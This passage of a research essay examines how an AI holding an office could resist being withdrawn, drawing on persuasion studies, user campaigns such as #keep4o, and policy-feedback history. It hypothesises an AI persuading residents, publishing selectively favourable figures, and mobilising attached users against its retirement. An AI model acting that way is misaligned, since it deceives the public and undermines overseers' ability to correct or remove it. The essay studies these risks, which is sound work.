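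Developers can also train a model to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as a much larger version of GPT-4o. They estimate that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points. An AI could therefore persuade people well without being the most advanced system of its time, and so could an AI working for its opponents.

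### Persuading people of false things

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Across the 2025 study, 81 percent of the AI's claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a recent version of GPT-4o to focus on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 percent. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims than the cause of the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

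Listeners were poor at noticing errors. In the contest with experts, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate deception on 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for it or against it. The study had no control group because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who chatted about something else. A version of GPT-4o without its safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o changed belief by about as much in each direction.

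When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in a theory by only 4.6 points when arguing for it, but still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against it. It sometimes refused to defend the theory. When it did defend one, it could still mislead people by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. An AI in a planning office could do the same by publishing figures only for the months in which it issued permits quickly, and a fact-checker would find nothing false in them.

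Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually followed the instruction to promote a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory, and belief in it fell by 14 points. So developers can build a capable model that resists orders to mislead people, but other leading developers had not done so.

### How much remains months later

In the 2025 study, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after the conversations with GPT-4o. About a third remained in the US election experiment.

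The longest follow-up comes from the contest with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 rated the policies again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

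These results suggest that most of the effect disappears early and a small part lasts. If the effect had kept shrinking by 60 percent a month, about a ten-thousandth of it would have remained after ten months, but about a seventh did. The comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different studies.

How much this fading matters depends on how people would withdraw recognition. If a town council votes each June on whether its AI may go on issuing permits, the AI only needs to persuade members in May. But residents could stop complying in large numbers at any time, so to prevent that the AI would have to keep them persuaded all year.

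An AI could try to build support by talking to people often, but none of these studies tested whether the effects of many conversations add up over years. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues argue, without measuring the effect, that private exchanges with an AI that agrees with its users can harden the views those users already hold. If so, regular contact would help an AI keep supporters more than win new ones.

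### Whether people would listen

The participants in these experiments were paid and had agreed to take part, and in the election studies they knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people can close the chat window. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any source they like. Participants in the 2025 study could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average, which is some evidence that people find the conversations interesting. Still, people who sign up for paid surveys may be more willing than most to discuss politics with a chatbot.

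An AI that already has institutional standing may reach people more easily than a campaign can, because people already have to deal with it. Few people who want a birth certificate from e-Albania would stay for a ten-minute argument, but its assistant could add a short message to every answer. The 2025 figures imply that reading a 200-word message immediately moved people by about 7 points. That figure also comes from paid participants, who had a reason to read to the end.

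### Opponents with an AI of their own

In the main part of each experiment, only one persuader argued with each participant. A real dispute over an AI's standing would probably have persuaders on both sides. Since chatbots were persuasive when arguing for either Harris or Trump, two equally active campaigns might largely cancel each other out.

Costello and colleagues came closest to testing this. After an AI had promoted a conspiracy theory to participants, the researchers told them that it had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. Conditions were close to ideal for the correction, because the second AI spoke immediately afterwards and knew exactly which claims to correct. Someone trying to answer a planning AI's private conversations with residents would usually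 have neither advantage.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory and rate how likely they would be to share it. After an AI had argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by about 24 percentage points. Arguing for the theory had little effect on what people would post, even when it changed what they believed. The researchers suggest that the side correcting falsehoods may therefore do better when chatbots compete. This would help people who oppose an AI that lies about its record, but not those who oppose an AI that really does issue permits in six days.

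Opponents also need a model that will argue their case. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if both sides in a dispute use the same few AI systems, the companies that build them could influence the outcome by deciding which positions their models will defend. A resident who asks a chatbot whether the town should keep its planning AI might be using a model from the company that made the planning AI.

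### From changed attitudes to action

An AI's constituency has to act when the AI's standing is in danger. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI conversations lead to action as well as agreement. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments using real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. People had to give their names and email addresses to sign. Talking to the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation about a non-political subject.

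AI also increased charitable donations more than professional canvassers did. In the last part of the contest with experts, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average share given by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for a conversation with canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on what they gave.

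The petition experiments also showed that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Concentrating on facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the AI combine several techniques, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for acting, raised it by 23.7 points. Most of the change in attitudes came from people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported it.

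An AI defending its standing could use both effects. Changing opponents' attitudes would make withdrawal easier to block. But an AI with some satisfied users might gain more by getting them to write to the council. It could do this without changing anyone's mind, so persuasion may be more useful to it than the fading of attitude effects suggests. However, signing a petition takes a minute, and none of these experiments measured whether people would attend hearings or campaign for months.

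The evidence on votes is weaker. About one in ten participants in Canada and Poland, and one in 25 in the US, reported a changed voting intention, according to News Central TV. If one voter in 25 switched from supporting withdrawal to opposing it, a 52 to 48 majority for withdrawal would become a 52 to 48 majority against. A shift of that size would decide only a close referendum, and people who report a new intention straight after a conversation may return to the old one before they vote.

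In the few real elections where voters could give an AI a public role, most declined. *Synthetic political actors* reports that VIC, an AI that ran for mayor through a human proxy, won 327 votes and came fourth of six. AI Steve, another chatbot-centred candidacy, won 179 votes and came last of eight. In Japan, the AI Mayor project received 2,761 votes for governor of Tokyo and came 17th of 56. The AI Anno campaign did much better, with 154,638 votes in the same election, and its successor party won 11 seats in the House of Representatives in 2026. But that movement used AI to help human politicians consult the public, rather than asking voters to hand their authority to a machine. Minor candidates usually lose, so these results are weak evidence of how well an AI could defend a position it already held.

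### An AI arguing for itself

None of these experiments was designed to test whether an AI could persuade people to support its own rights, continued operation or authority. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with harmful aims could persuade its auditors, but they did not test this. One petition in the 2026 study opposed facial recognition, so the AI was arguing against a use of AI.

People might discount an AI's arguments if they knew it had something to gain. Research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive, but such a label doesn't show whether the AI has a stake in the outcome. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. An AI's case for itself might therefore work best on people who were already inclined to keep the AI.

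Unlike the chatbots in these studies, an AI in office might also control the records that everyone else needs to judge its performance. If facts persuade people and they can't easily tell which ones are false, that control could matter more than skill in argument. Residents would still have their own experience, and a builder who has waited a year for a permit is unlikely to believe that the average wait is six days.

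Researchers could test much of this fairly cheaply. They could let people use an AI service for several weeks, have the AI argue against its replacement, and compare the effect with that of a person or an unrelated AI making the same case. They could then let the users decide whether to keep the service, and ask them again a year later.

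## Whether emotional attachment stops an AI from being withdrawn

The persuasion experiments tested conversations of about ten minutes, but some people have talked to the same AI every day for months or years and think of it as a friend or partner. They don't need to be persuaded to keep it, and losing it would hurt them far more than losing a quick permit service would hurt a builder. Several companies have withdrawn systems that people were attached to in this way. None of these systems held an office, so these cases are evidence of how well attached users can resist a company or regulator, but not of whether they would defend an AI's authority over other people.

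### Replika, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5

Replika is an app on which people create an AI friend or partner. In February 2023 Luka, the company that runs it, blocked erotic role-play with these companions. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) cites research in which users described the change as their companion's death. In March, Luka restored the earlier version for people who had joined before February. Luka sold little besides companionship, so losing the customers who wanted it most would have seriously hurt its business.

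OpenAI's GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that people used for both work and company, was the default in ChatGPT for 451 days. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and took it away from most users without warning. Thousands of them protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI gave way within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026), and restored the model for paying customers.

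Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, collected 1,482 English-language #keep4o posts from 6 to 14 August. About 27 percent expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6 percent did both. In 22.5 percent of the posts, people treated it as a companion. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

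The sample came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28 percent of the posts. It can't show how common such feelings were among ChatGPT's users, most of whom posted nothing. But the people who did post knew who could help them, and they sent 231 of the sample's 598 replies to the account of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Lai also found that among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" about OpenAI's change, 52 percent claimed that users had rights in the matter, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no language about losing a choice. Grief was about equally common in both groups. The first group is small, and the comparison doesn't establish that the lack of choice caused the claims about rights.

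The reprieve lasted six months. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. A petition against the retirement gathered more than 20,000 signatures, and some users threatened to cancel their subscriptions or wrote to OpenAI's investors, including Microsoft and SoftBank, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion as OpenAI retires GPT-4o*. OpenAI retired the model anyway, and a few days later it also stopped supplying developers with the version that fans considered the most communicative.

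OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of newer models. OpenAI did not say how many people this was, but press reports estimated about 800,000 by assuming that ChatGPT had 800 million users. If the percentage covers all users, it understates how popular GPT-4o was among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. By the press estimate, the petition had one signature for every 40 daily users of the model.

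OpenAI had also begun to limit GPT-4o before retiring it. Wu (2026) reports in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that in September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Attached users had won back access to GPT-4o, but OpenAI could still replace it in the conversations that mattered most to them.

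Wu used another OpenAI model to classify 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026. Besides expressing affection, users argued that the replacements were inadequate and that OpenAI had handled the change unreasonably. Some of the campaign was therefore an ordinary customer complaint that people could reasonably have made about software they felt nothing for.

Some GPT-4o users moved to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then faced losing that too. In 2026, members of the Reddit group r/MyBoyfriendIsAI circulated a petition to save it. IBTimes UK's *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* quotes a member who wrote, "I haven't stopped grieving," but doesn't give the number of signatures. Anthropic gave developers two months' notice and retired the model from its developer service on 30 November, according to its *Model deprecations*.

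### China's rules on AI companions

The government started the withdrawal in China, which probably affected far more people who were attached to an AI. On 10 April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules for services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. The rules took effect on 15 July. They don't apply to customer service, work assistants and similar tools unless these offer such interaction.

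The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 forbids providers from catering to users excessively in ways that induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service. Under Article 18, a provider that notices signs of dependence must remind the user that the replies come from an AI. Article 14 bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Article 6 encourages the use of such AI services to keep older people company.

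Press reports described this as a ban on services that induce emotional dependence, which may be wider than the text. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) also joins dependence and damage to real relationships with "and". If both are required, an adult could lawfully have an AI companion that left her other relationships intact. According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools*, providers must judge for themselves much of what the rules cover, and the leading companies all removed custom personas first. Users design these characters themselves, often modelling them on a celebrity, a former partner or a dead relative.

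Tencent's chatbot Yuanbao dropped its personas in June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest chatbots, shut theirs down by 15 July, about ten days after telling users. Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million. Nobody has published how many of these users had a companion. The last available figure is from 2024, when Doubao users had created more than 8 million personas, with some users making several. Doubao had 26 million monthly users then, so the number of personas may have grown a great deal since.

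Many users were distraught. NDTV Profit's *Beijing Edict Leaves Chinese With Virtual Lovers Heartbroken* reported that Yan Yongqi, a 19-year-old student, had exchanged 280,000 messages with her virtual boyfriend in little more than a year. Another woman, who had modelled her companion on her former boyfriend, joined a group to defend users' rights. She moved the companion's data to Maoxiang, another ByteDance app, and paid for a new version on a third platform, but she told Sixth Tone in *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) that it never felt the same. Some parents, though, were relieved that their children would lose access.

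Doubao had not reopened the feature by September, and it scheduled the data for permanent deletion on 15 October. The government and the big companies had ended millions of relationships with particular AI companions, but people in China could still find companions elsewhere. Maoxiang is built around them, and smaller apps kept running.

### How training can produce attachment

Replika and the Chinese personas were products for people who wanted company. OpenAI did not sell GPT-4o mainly as a companion, yet people became attached to it anyway. This can happen without the company or the AI intending it, because developers commonly train chatbots on what people like:

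1. People compare two replies and choose the one they prefer.
2. The developer trains a second model to predict those choices.
3. The developer adjusts the chatbot so that it gives more of the replies that score well.

Suppose people choose the warmer of two equally accurate replies 55 percent of the time. In a standard version of this method, training multiplies the odds of the warmer reply by

(0.55 / 0.45)^(1/β),

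where β measures how strongly the developer holds the chatbot to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.4. A chatbot that used to give the warmer reply half the time would now give it 88 percent of the time. People had only a slight preference for warmth, but the chatbot would be warm in almost every conversation.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and soon withdrew it because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened other signals that kept flattery in check. The episode shows that training on approval can change a chatbot's manner in ways its developer doesn't want, and that a developer who notices can reverse the change.

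Liking a chatbot's reply is very different from grieving for a model, and ratings of single replies don't measure whether people will miss the chatbot a year later. Memory, a familiar voice and habit may matter as much as flattery. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement, which would make their attachment a safety concern. But the paper reports finding no earlier study that had measured the claims behind the #keep4o campaign. Such training could plausibly lead users to protest, but there is little evidence that it does.

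If the link is real, human support is being cultivated without anyone planning it. A rule against intending to make people dependent, such as China's Article 10, would not cover this. The reminders in Article 18 come closer because they depend on the user's behavior rather than the company's intent.

Attachment can also influence the next model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, but its successors took on some of what its supporters had liked about it. OpenAI says that these supporters' feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, to which it added settings for warmth and enthusiasm.

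### Why some campaigns worked

| Case | People attached | Who could decide | Cost of keeping it | Substitutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika role-play, 2023 | Part of one app's users | Luka | Possible legal and reputational trouble | Few of the same kind | Restored for earlier users |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | Unknown | OpenAI | Low at first, since developers still used it | GPT-5, which many disliked | Restored for paying users |
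| GPT-4o, February 2026 | Some of the 0.1 percent who used it each day | OpenAI | Running an extra model for few users | Warmer GPT models and rivals such as Claude | Retired from ChatGPT |
| Doubao and Qwen personas, July 2026 | Unknown, probably millions | Regulators and the companies | Risk of penalties | Maoxiang and smaller apps | Removed |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2026 | Unknown | Anthropic | Running an extra model | Newer Claude models | Retired for developers |

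The two attempts to retire GPT-4o are the most useful comparison because they involved the same company, the same model and many of the same users. In August, OpenAI gave no notice, and many users disliked the replacement. By February, it had given two weeks' notice and made its newer models warmer, and most people had switched to them. Any of these changes could explain why the second attempt succeeded, but the newer models probably mattered most because they reduced how many people objected and how much each of them had to lose.

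As users left GPT-4o, keeping it available cost more per remaining user, because part of the cost of running a model is fixed. If that fixed cost were $1 million a month, it would be $1.25 per user with 800,000 users, but $50 with 20,000. A company that faces protests can therefore restore a model, offer something better and wait for users to switch.

The Chinese users were probably the largest attached group and got the least, so the number of people attached doesn't explain the results. They got the least because the people deciding did not depend on them, which in selectorate theory places them outside the winning coalition. The fines were small, at no more than 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), but regulators could also order a company to stop offering the service. A company with hundreds of millions of other users had little reason to risk such an order to keep its personas. An observer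 quoted in Global Times' *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* thought the shutdowns might also have saved money on a business with limited commercial prospects.

Luka and OpenAI did depend on their customers, who could cancel. But those customers had no vote, and OpenAI could lose most of GPT-4o's remaining users without losing much of its business. People attached to an AI that worked for an elected council would be better placed to prevent its withdrawal, because council members need votes. They would also be unusually likely to write letters and attend hearings. Attachment could give them as strong a reason to act as the payments in the blocking example, at no cost to the AI.

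People who are emotionally attached to an AI might defend only the part of it they care about. Someone who talks to a planning assistant every evening may not mind if the council takes away its power to grant permits, so long as the conversations continue. Ending the AI's powers but keeping its services could therefore avoid their opposition, unless the AI persuaded them that losing the powers would harm it, or they saw its office as part of who it was.

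There is also little evidence about what happens when AI companions are removed altogether. OpenAI and Anthropic each replaced one of their own models with another, and China's platforms left their general assistants running. A government that tried to remove every substitute would face all the groups in the table at once, along with people who had never joined a campaign because they could always switch apps.

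### How developers manage retirement

Anthropic has gone furthest in setting out how it will retire models. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, it promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and Anthropic could use them to run a model again. It also promises to interview each model before retirement and record its preferences, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to retiring models, and Anthropic published a page of guidance for those users.

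Keeping a withdrawn model's weights could weaken a campaign to bring it back, because users no longer face a permanent loss and the company can correct a mistake. It could also prolong the campaign, because supporters can ask for a stored model back every year, whereas the owner of a persona that ByteDance has deleted has nothing left to ask for.

Advance notice also has mixed effects. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. This gives people time to find a substitute and, based on Lai's evidence, may make them less likely to feel that the company has forced the change on them, but it also gives them time to organise. Even so, OpenAI gave in to GPT-4o's supporters after removing the model without notice, but not after announcing its retirement two weeks ahead.

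Attachment has helped keep one model available after its retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but continued to offer it to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives as one reason that many users and staff loved the model. Anthropic also started a weekly newsletter for the model, which had requested somewhere to publish its reflections. Staff review each essay before posting it but do not edit it, and they set a high bar for rejecting one.

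Continued access costs Anthropic money but gives Opus 3 no authority over anyone, so it is a much safer concession to attached users than leaving an AI in a position of authority. The newsletter is a different kind of concession because it lets a retired model reach the public and perhaps gain supporters. This case carries little risk because Opus 3 had said it was at peace with its retirement. But a company that gave a newsletter to a model that objected to being retired would be helping it campaign against the decision.

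Anthropic has not promised to treat other models this way, and says that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. A commenter on *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questioned this cost claim on the grounds that OpenAI offers developers about 100 models. If costs fall, more users will be able to ask why their favourite model can't be treated like Opus 3.

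OpenAI has relied more on replacing models quickly. It retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after releasing it. People have less time to grow attached to a model that is the default for a few months than to one that stays for 451 days, so frequent replacement may work like a term limit. But if each new model keeps the last one's personality, users may become attached to ChatGPT rather than to any one model.

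Developers could also set a model's retirement date before anyone becomes attached to it. Anthropic already publishes a tentative earliest retirement date for each current model, such as 22 September 2027 for Claude Opus 5.5. These dates are not deadlines, so a model stays available until somebody at Anthropic decides to retire it. If a model had a fixed final date, its supporters would have to win an extension to keep it available.

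## Whether payments and shared benefits make withdrawal impossible

People who feel nothing for an AI might still defend it if it gave them money or lowered their living costs. No AI has handed out enough money for researchers to study this effect. But governments have paid large groups of people for more than a century, and companies have won over customers with cheap services that politicians later tried to restrict. The people who benefited sometimes stopped politicians from cutting the payments or restricting the services, and sometimes only delayed them.

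### How benefits create their own defenders

Policy feedback occurs when a policy creates groups that defend it. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) cites the pensions of American Civil War veterans. Congress made the pensions more generous, and the veterans then organised to demand better ones. This reverses the usual order, in which a group lobbies for a benefit before getting it.

The best-studied case is Social Security, the American public pension. Campbell notes in *How Social Security Encourages Older Americans to Be Active Citizens* that older people were once the least politically active age group. Congress created the pension in 1935, and by the 1970s it covered nearly all older Americans. By the early 1980s they voted, gave money to campaigns and contacted officials more than younger people did. The pension had given them a steady income, free time and a reason to care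 what the government did.

Richer people take part more in most of politics. In *Self-Interest, Social Security, and the Distinctive Participation Patterns of Senior Citizens*, Campbell (2002) reasoned that Social Security should reverse this pattern, because poorer pensioners depend on it more. In 1992 the poorest two fifths of older Americans got over 80 percent of their income from it, compared with 18 percent for the richest fifth. In a 1990 survey, poorer pensioners were more likely to have complained to an official about their payments in the past five years. Pensioners with high incomes were also less likely to vote or give money with Social Security in mind.

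The sample included only 235 people aged 65 or over, and the model's estimated chance of having complained was 6 percent or less, even among the poorest. But a few percent of a very large group can send legislators a lot of letters.

The pension also made older people easier to organise. Campbell argues that they had little in common politically until the government began paying people based on age, which gave parties and campaign groups an audience to appeal to. About half of older Americans belonged to AARP, the largest of these groups. Pierson explains that AARP attracted members partly by selling health insurance that filled gaps in public coverage, and these members made it a larger lobby.

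An AI might gain supporters this way even if someone else pays for the benefit. Pierson cites research by Bo Rothstein on countries where trade unions ran the unemployment insurance funds. Workers there had a strong reason to join a union, and membership rose quickly and stayed higher than elsewhere. If an AI handled a town's housing benefit, recipients might similarly give it credit for money that came from taxpayers.

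In 1981 the Reagan administration tried to cut pensions for early retirees and delay cost-of-living increases. Older people sent Congress a surge of letters, and the proposals soon failed. But in 1983, with the pension fund close to running out, Congress delayed an increase by six months and raised the retirement age for future pensioners. Congress controls these payments, and older voters could not prevent every cut once most politicians agreed that money was short.

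### Benefits that are costly to replace

Some benefits make withdrawal more expensive for everyone. Suppose a worker pays $100 a week towards retired people's pensions. If the government moved to private saving, she might have to save another $100 while still paying the first $100, because those pensioners had planned their lives around their pensions. Pierson calls this the double-payment problem and thinks it made privatising Social Security unthinkable under Reagan. Britain's earnings-related pension was much less mature, and Margaret Thatcher's government managed a large shift to private provision.

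An AI could make withdrawal similarly difficult without paying anyone, if people came to depend on it in the way that Barnett rates as difficult to reverse. Ending its powers in its tenth year could then be far harder for a town than ending them in its first.

### Benefits that win few defenders

In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer repeat Campbell's criticism that researchers in the field mainly study policies that did create defenders. Model Cities, an American urban renewal programme of the 1960s, is an example of one that did not. Its reformers wanted to concentrate money on a dozen distressed cities, but by the time Congress passed the law, 227 congressional districts were eligible for a share of the same total. Each area's share was so small that no group was keen to keep the programme, and the government folded it into another one a few years later. An AI that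 spread its profits too thinly could have the same problem.

Delaying benefits also weakens support. The government began collecting the Social Security tax in 1937 but planned to pay no monthly pensions until 1942. Congress brought the date forward to 1940 because the programme was losing popularity to a rival form of old-age assistance that was already paying people.

Recipients can turn against a benefit. In 1988 Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged richer recipients up to $800 extra. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the full $800. Support collapsed even among poorer recipients, who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. An AI that helped people could lose their support in the same way if its opponents misled them about what the help cost.

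Still, most spending programmes survive. Patashnik and Zelizer cite an estimate that an American programme has about a 1 percent chance of ending in each of its first ten years, so about 90 percent last the decade (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). The risk is higher when the party balance in Congress differs from that of the Congress that created the programme. These figures cover programmes with weak and strong constituencies alike, so they don't measure how much beneficiaries contribute to a programme's survival.

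### How reformers have removed protected groups

Until 1978 a federal agency, the Civil Aeronautics Board, decided which American airlines could fly where and at what price. This protected established airlines from competition. When Congress deregulated the industry, it also set an end date for the board, which closed on 31 December 1984, according to Smith and Cox in *Airline Deregulation*. The airlines that had gained most from regulation went bankrupt, and new airlines appeared that had an interest in keeping the new system.

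The Tax Reform Act of 1986 closed many tax loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax law unchanged. Companies kept lobbying, President George H. W. Bush pushed for new corporate loopholes, and the tax code filled up with exceptions again. In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik concludes from cases like this that a reform lasts if it destroys the arrangements that supported the old policy. *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman, 2008), a review of the book by an official who had led one of the reforms it covers, highlights a less visible kind of defeat that Patashnik calls smothering, in which the reform stays on the books while later policies destroy its purpose.

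If a council took away its AI's right to grant permits but kept the AI's contract and hired no planners, builders might soon persuade it to let the AI approve small extensions, then larger ones. Withdrawal would be more likely to last if the council rebuilt its planning office. Policy feedback would then work against the AI, because the new planners would have jobs to defend.

### Alaska's dividend

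The clearest case of shared profits is in Alaska. The state invested part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund, now worth about $83 billion, and has paid residents a yearly dividend from the fund's earnings since 1982. Nearly everyone gets the same amount. In 2025 more than 600,000 people were eligible (Alaska Department of Revenue, *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that some people spend the dividend on a holiday, while others rely on it for groceries and fuel.

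In September 1999 the state asked voters whether, after paying dividends, it should use some of the fund's earnings to help balance the budget. The vote was only advisory, but 83 percent said no, and politicians avoided using the earnings this way for more than a decade.

Then oil prices collapsed, and the state faced a huge deficit. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, so residents got $1,022 each instead of about $2,050. A state senator and two former senators sued, arguing that the formula in state law obliged Alaska to pay in full. In August 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them in *Wielechowski v. State*, holding that the legislature has to approve the dividend like any other spending and that the governor may veto it. According to the Juneau Empire, the formula remains in law, but legislators don't have to follow it.

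| Year | Dividend | Added energy payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2,622 | $662 | $3,284 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none | $1,312 |
| 2024 | $1,404 | $298 | $1,702 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none | $1,000 |
| 2026 | $1,000 | $200 | $1,200 |

Alaskans have protected the existence of their dividend much better than its size. The state has paid one every year, but after inflation the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, according to the Juneau Independent (2026). The ruling made cuts easier because the state no longer pays the dividend by default, and politicians now have to vote for it every year.

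Politicians seem to use that power with elections in mind. The Juneau Empire reports that legislators have approved larger payments in election years since 2020. Some of this may be chance, because wars raised oil prices in 2022 and 2026 and gave the state more to spend. Walker dropped his re-election campaign in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising full dividends and repayment of the earlier cuts. He could not deliver these alone, because the governor can veto budget items but not add to them, as KTOO's *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026) explains.

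The fund's managers have no say in the dividend and get little protection from it, because the legislature could replace them and keep paying it. If an AI managed the fund's investments, residents would have a reason to defend the AI only if they thought it earned more than a replacement would, or that the payments would stop if it were removed.

### When customers defend a company

Cheap or convenient services can win defenders too. In *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2020), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen use the term "platform power" for the influence that companies such as Amazon and Google gain from consumers who rely on them. These companies lobby and donate as other companies do, but politicians also hesitate to regulate them for fear of annoying their users. The users need not organise or even think of themselves as allies. Culpepper and Thelen argue that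 this alliance can break when an issue leads people to think as citizens instead of consumers, for instance when they learn how a company has used their data.

In July 2015, New York City Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit the growth of Uber and similar car services while the city studied traffic. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed long waits or no cars, and invited customers to email the mayor and council. It also ran television advertisements, and the governor sided with the company. Within days, the city dropped the cap and settled for a study.

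Three years later the council voted 39 to 6 to pause most new licences for such cars for a year. Uber campaigned again and lost. By then the number of for-hire vehicles in the city had risen from about 63,000 to more than 100,000, and several drivers in financial trouble had killed themselves. Drivers' groups wanted the cap, and they had far more at stake than a passenger who might wait a few more minutes. The cap also left the existing cars on the road, so passengers lost nothing immediately. Uber had delayed the limit by three years and used that time to grow.

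TikTok's campaign failed faster. In March 2024 a House committee was considering a bill to ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. TikTok urged users to call their representatives, and thousands did. The committee approved the bill 50 to 0 that day, and the House passed it 352 to 65 the following week. Some members took the calls, many from teenagers, as proof that the app could be used to influence Americans. In Culpepper and Thelen's terms, TikTok appealed to its users as consumers while Congress was debating national security.

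TikTok survived anyway. President Biden signed the law in April 2024, the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, and the app went offline for less than a day. Donald Trump then took office and repeatedly told his government not to enforce the law. He credited TikTok with helping him win over young voters. In January 2026 ByteDance completed a deal that gave a new American company control of the app's US operations. Oracle, Silver Lake and the Emirati investor MGX each hold 15 percent of the new company, and ByteDance kept 19.9 percent.

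Users kept TikTok, but ByteDance lost majority control of it. Users who called Congress had not changed enough votes to stop the law, but a president who valued TikTok's audience delayed its enforcement after both houses had passed it and a court had upheld it. Someone defending an AI could also win after a repeal passes, since it has little effect until officials carry it out.

A large number of users does not by itself make withdrawal impossible. India banned TikTok in June 2020, when the app had roughly 200 million users there. Many of them moved to Instagram and YouTube, and the ban stayed in place.

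### Truth Terminal and its token holders

Some people have already had a financial stake in an AI's fame. Andy Ayrey created Truth Terminal, a chatbot that began posting on X in 2024, often about an obscene joke religion. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it a $50,000 grant in bitcoin. That October an unknown person created a cryptocurrency token called GOAT, based on the joke, and Truth Terminal promoted it. Within weeks GOAT's total market value exceeded $1 billion.

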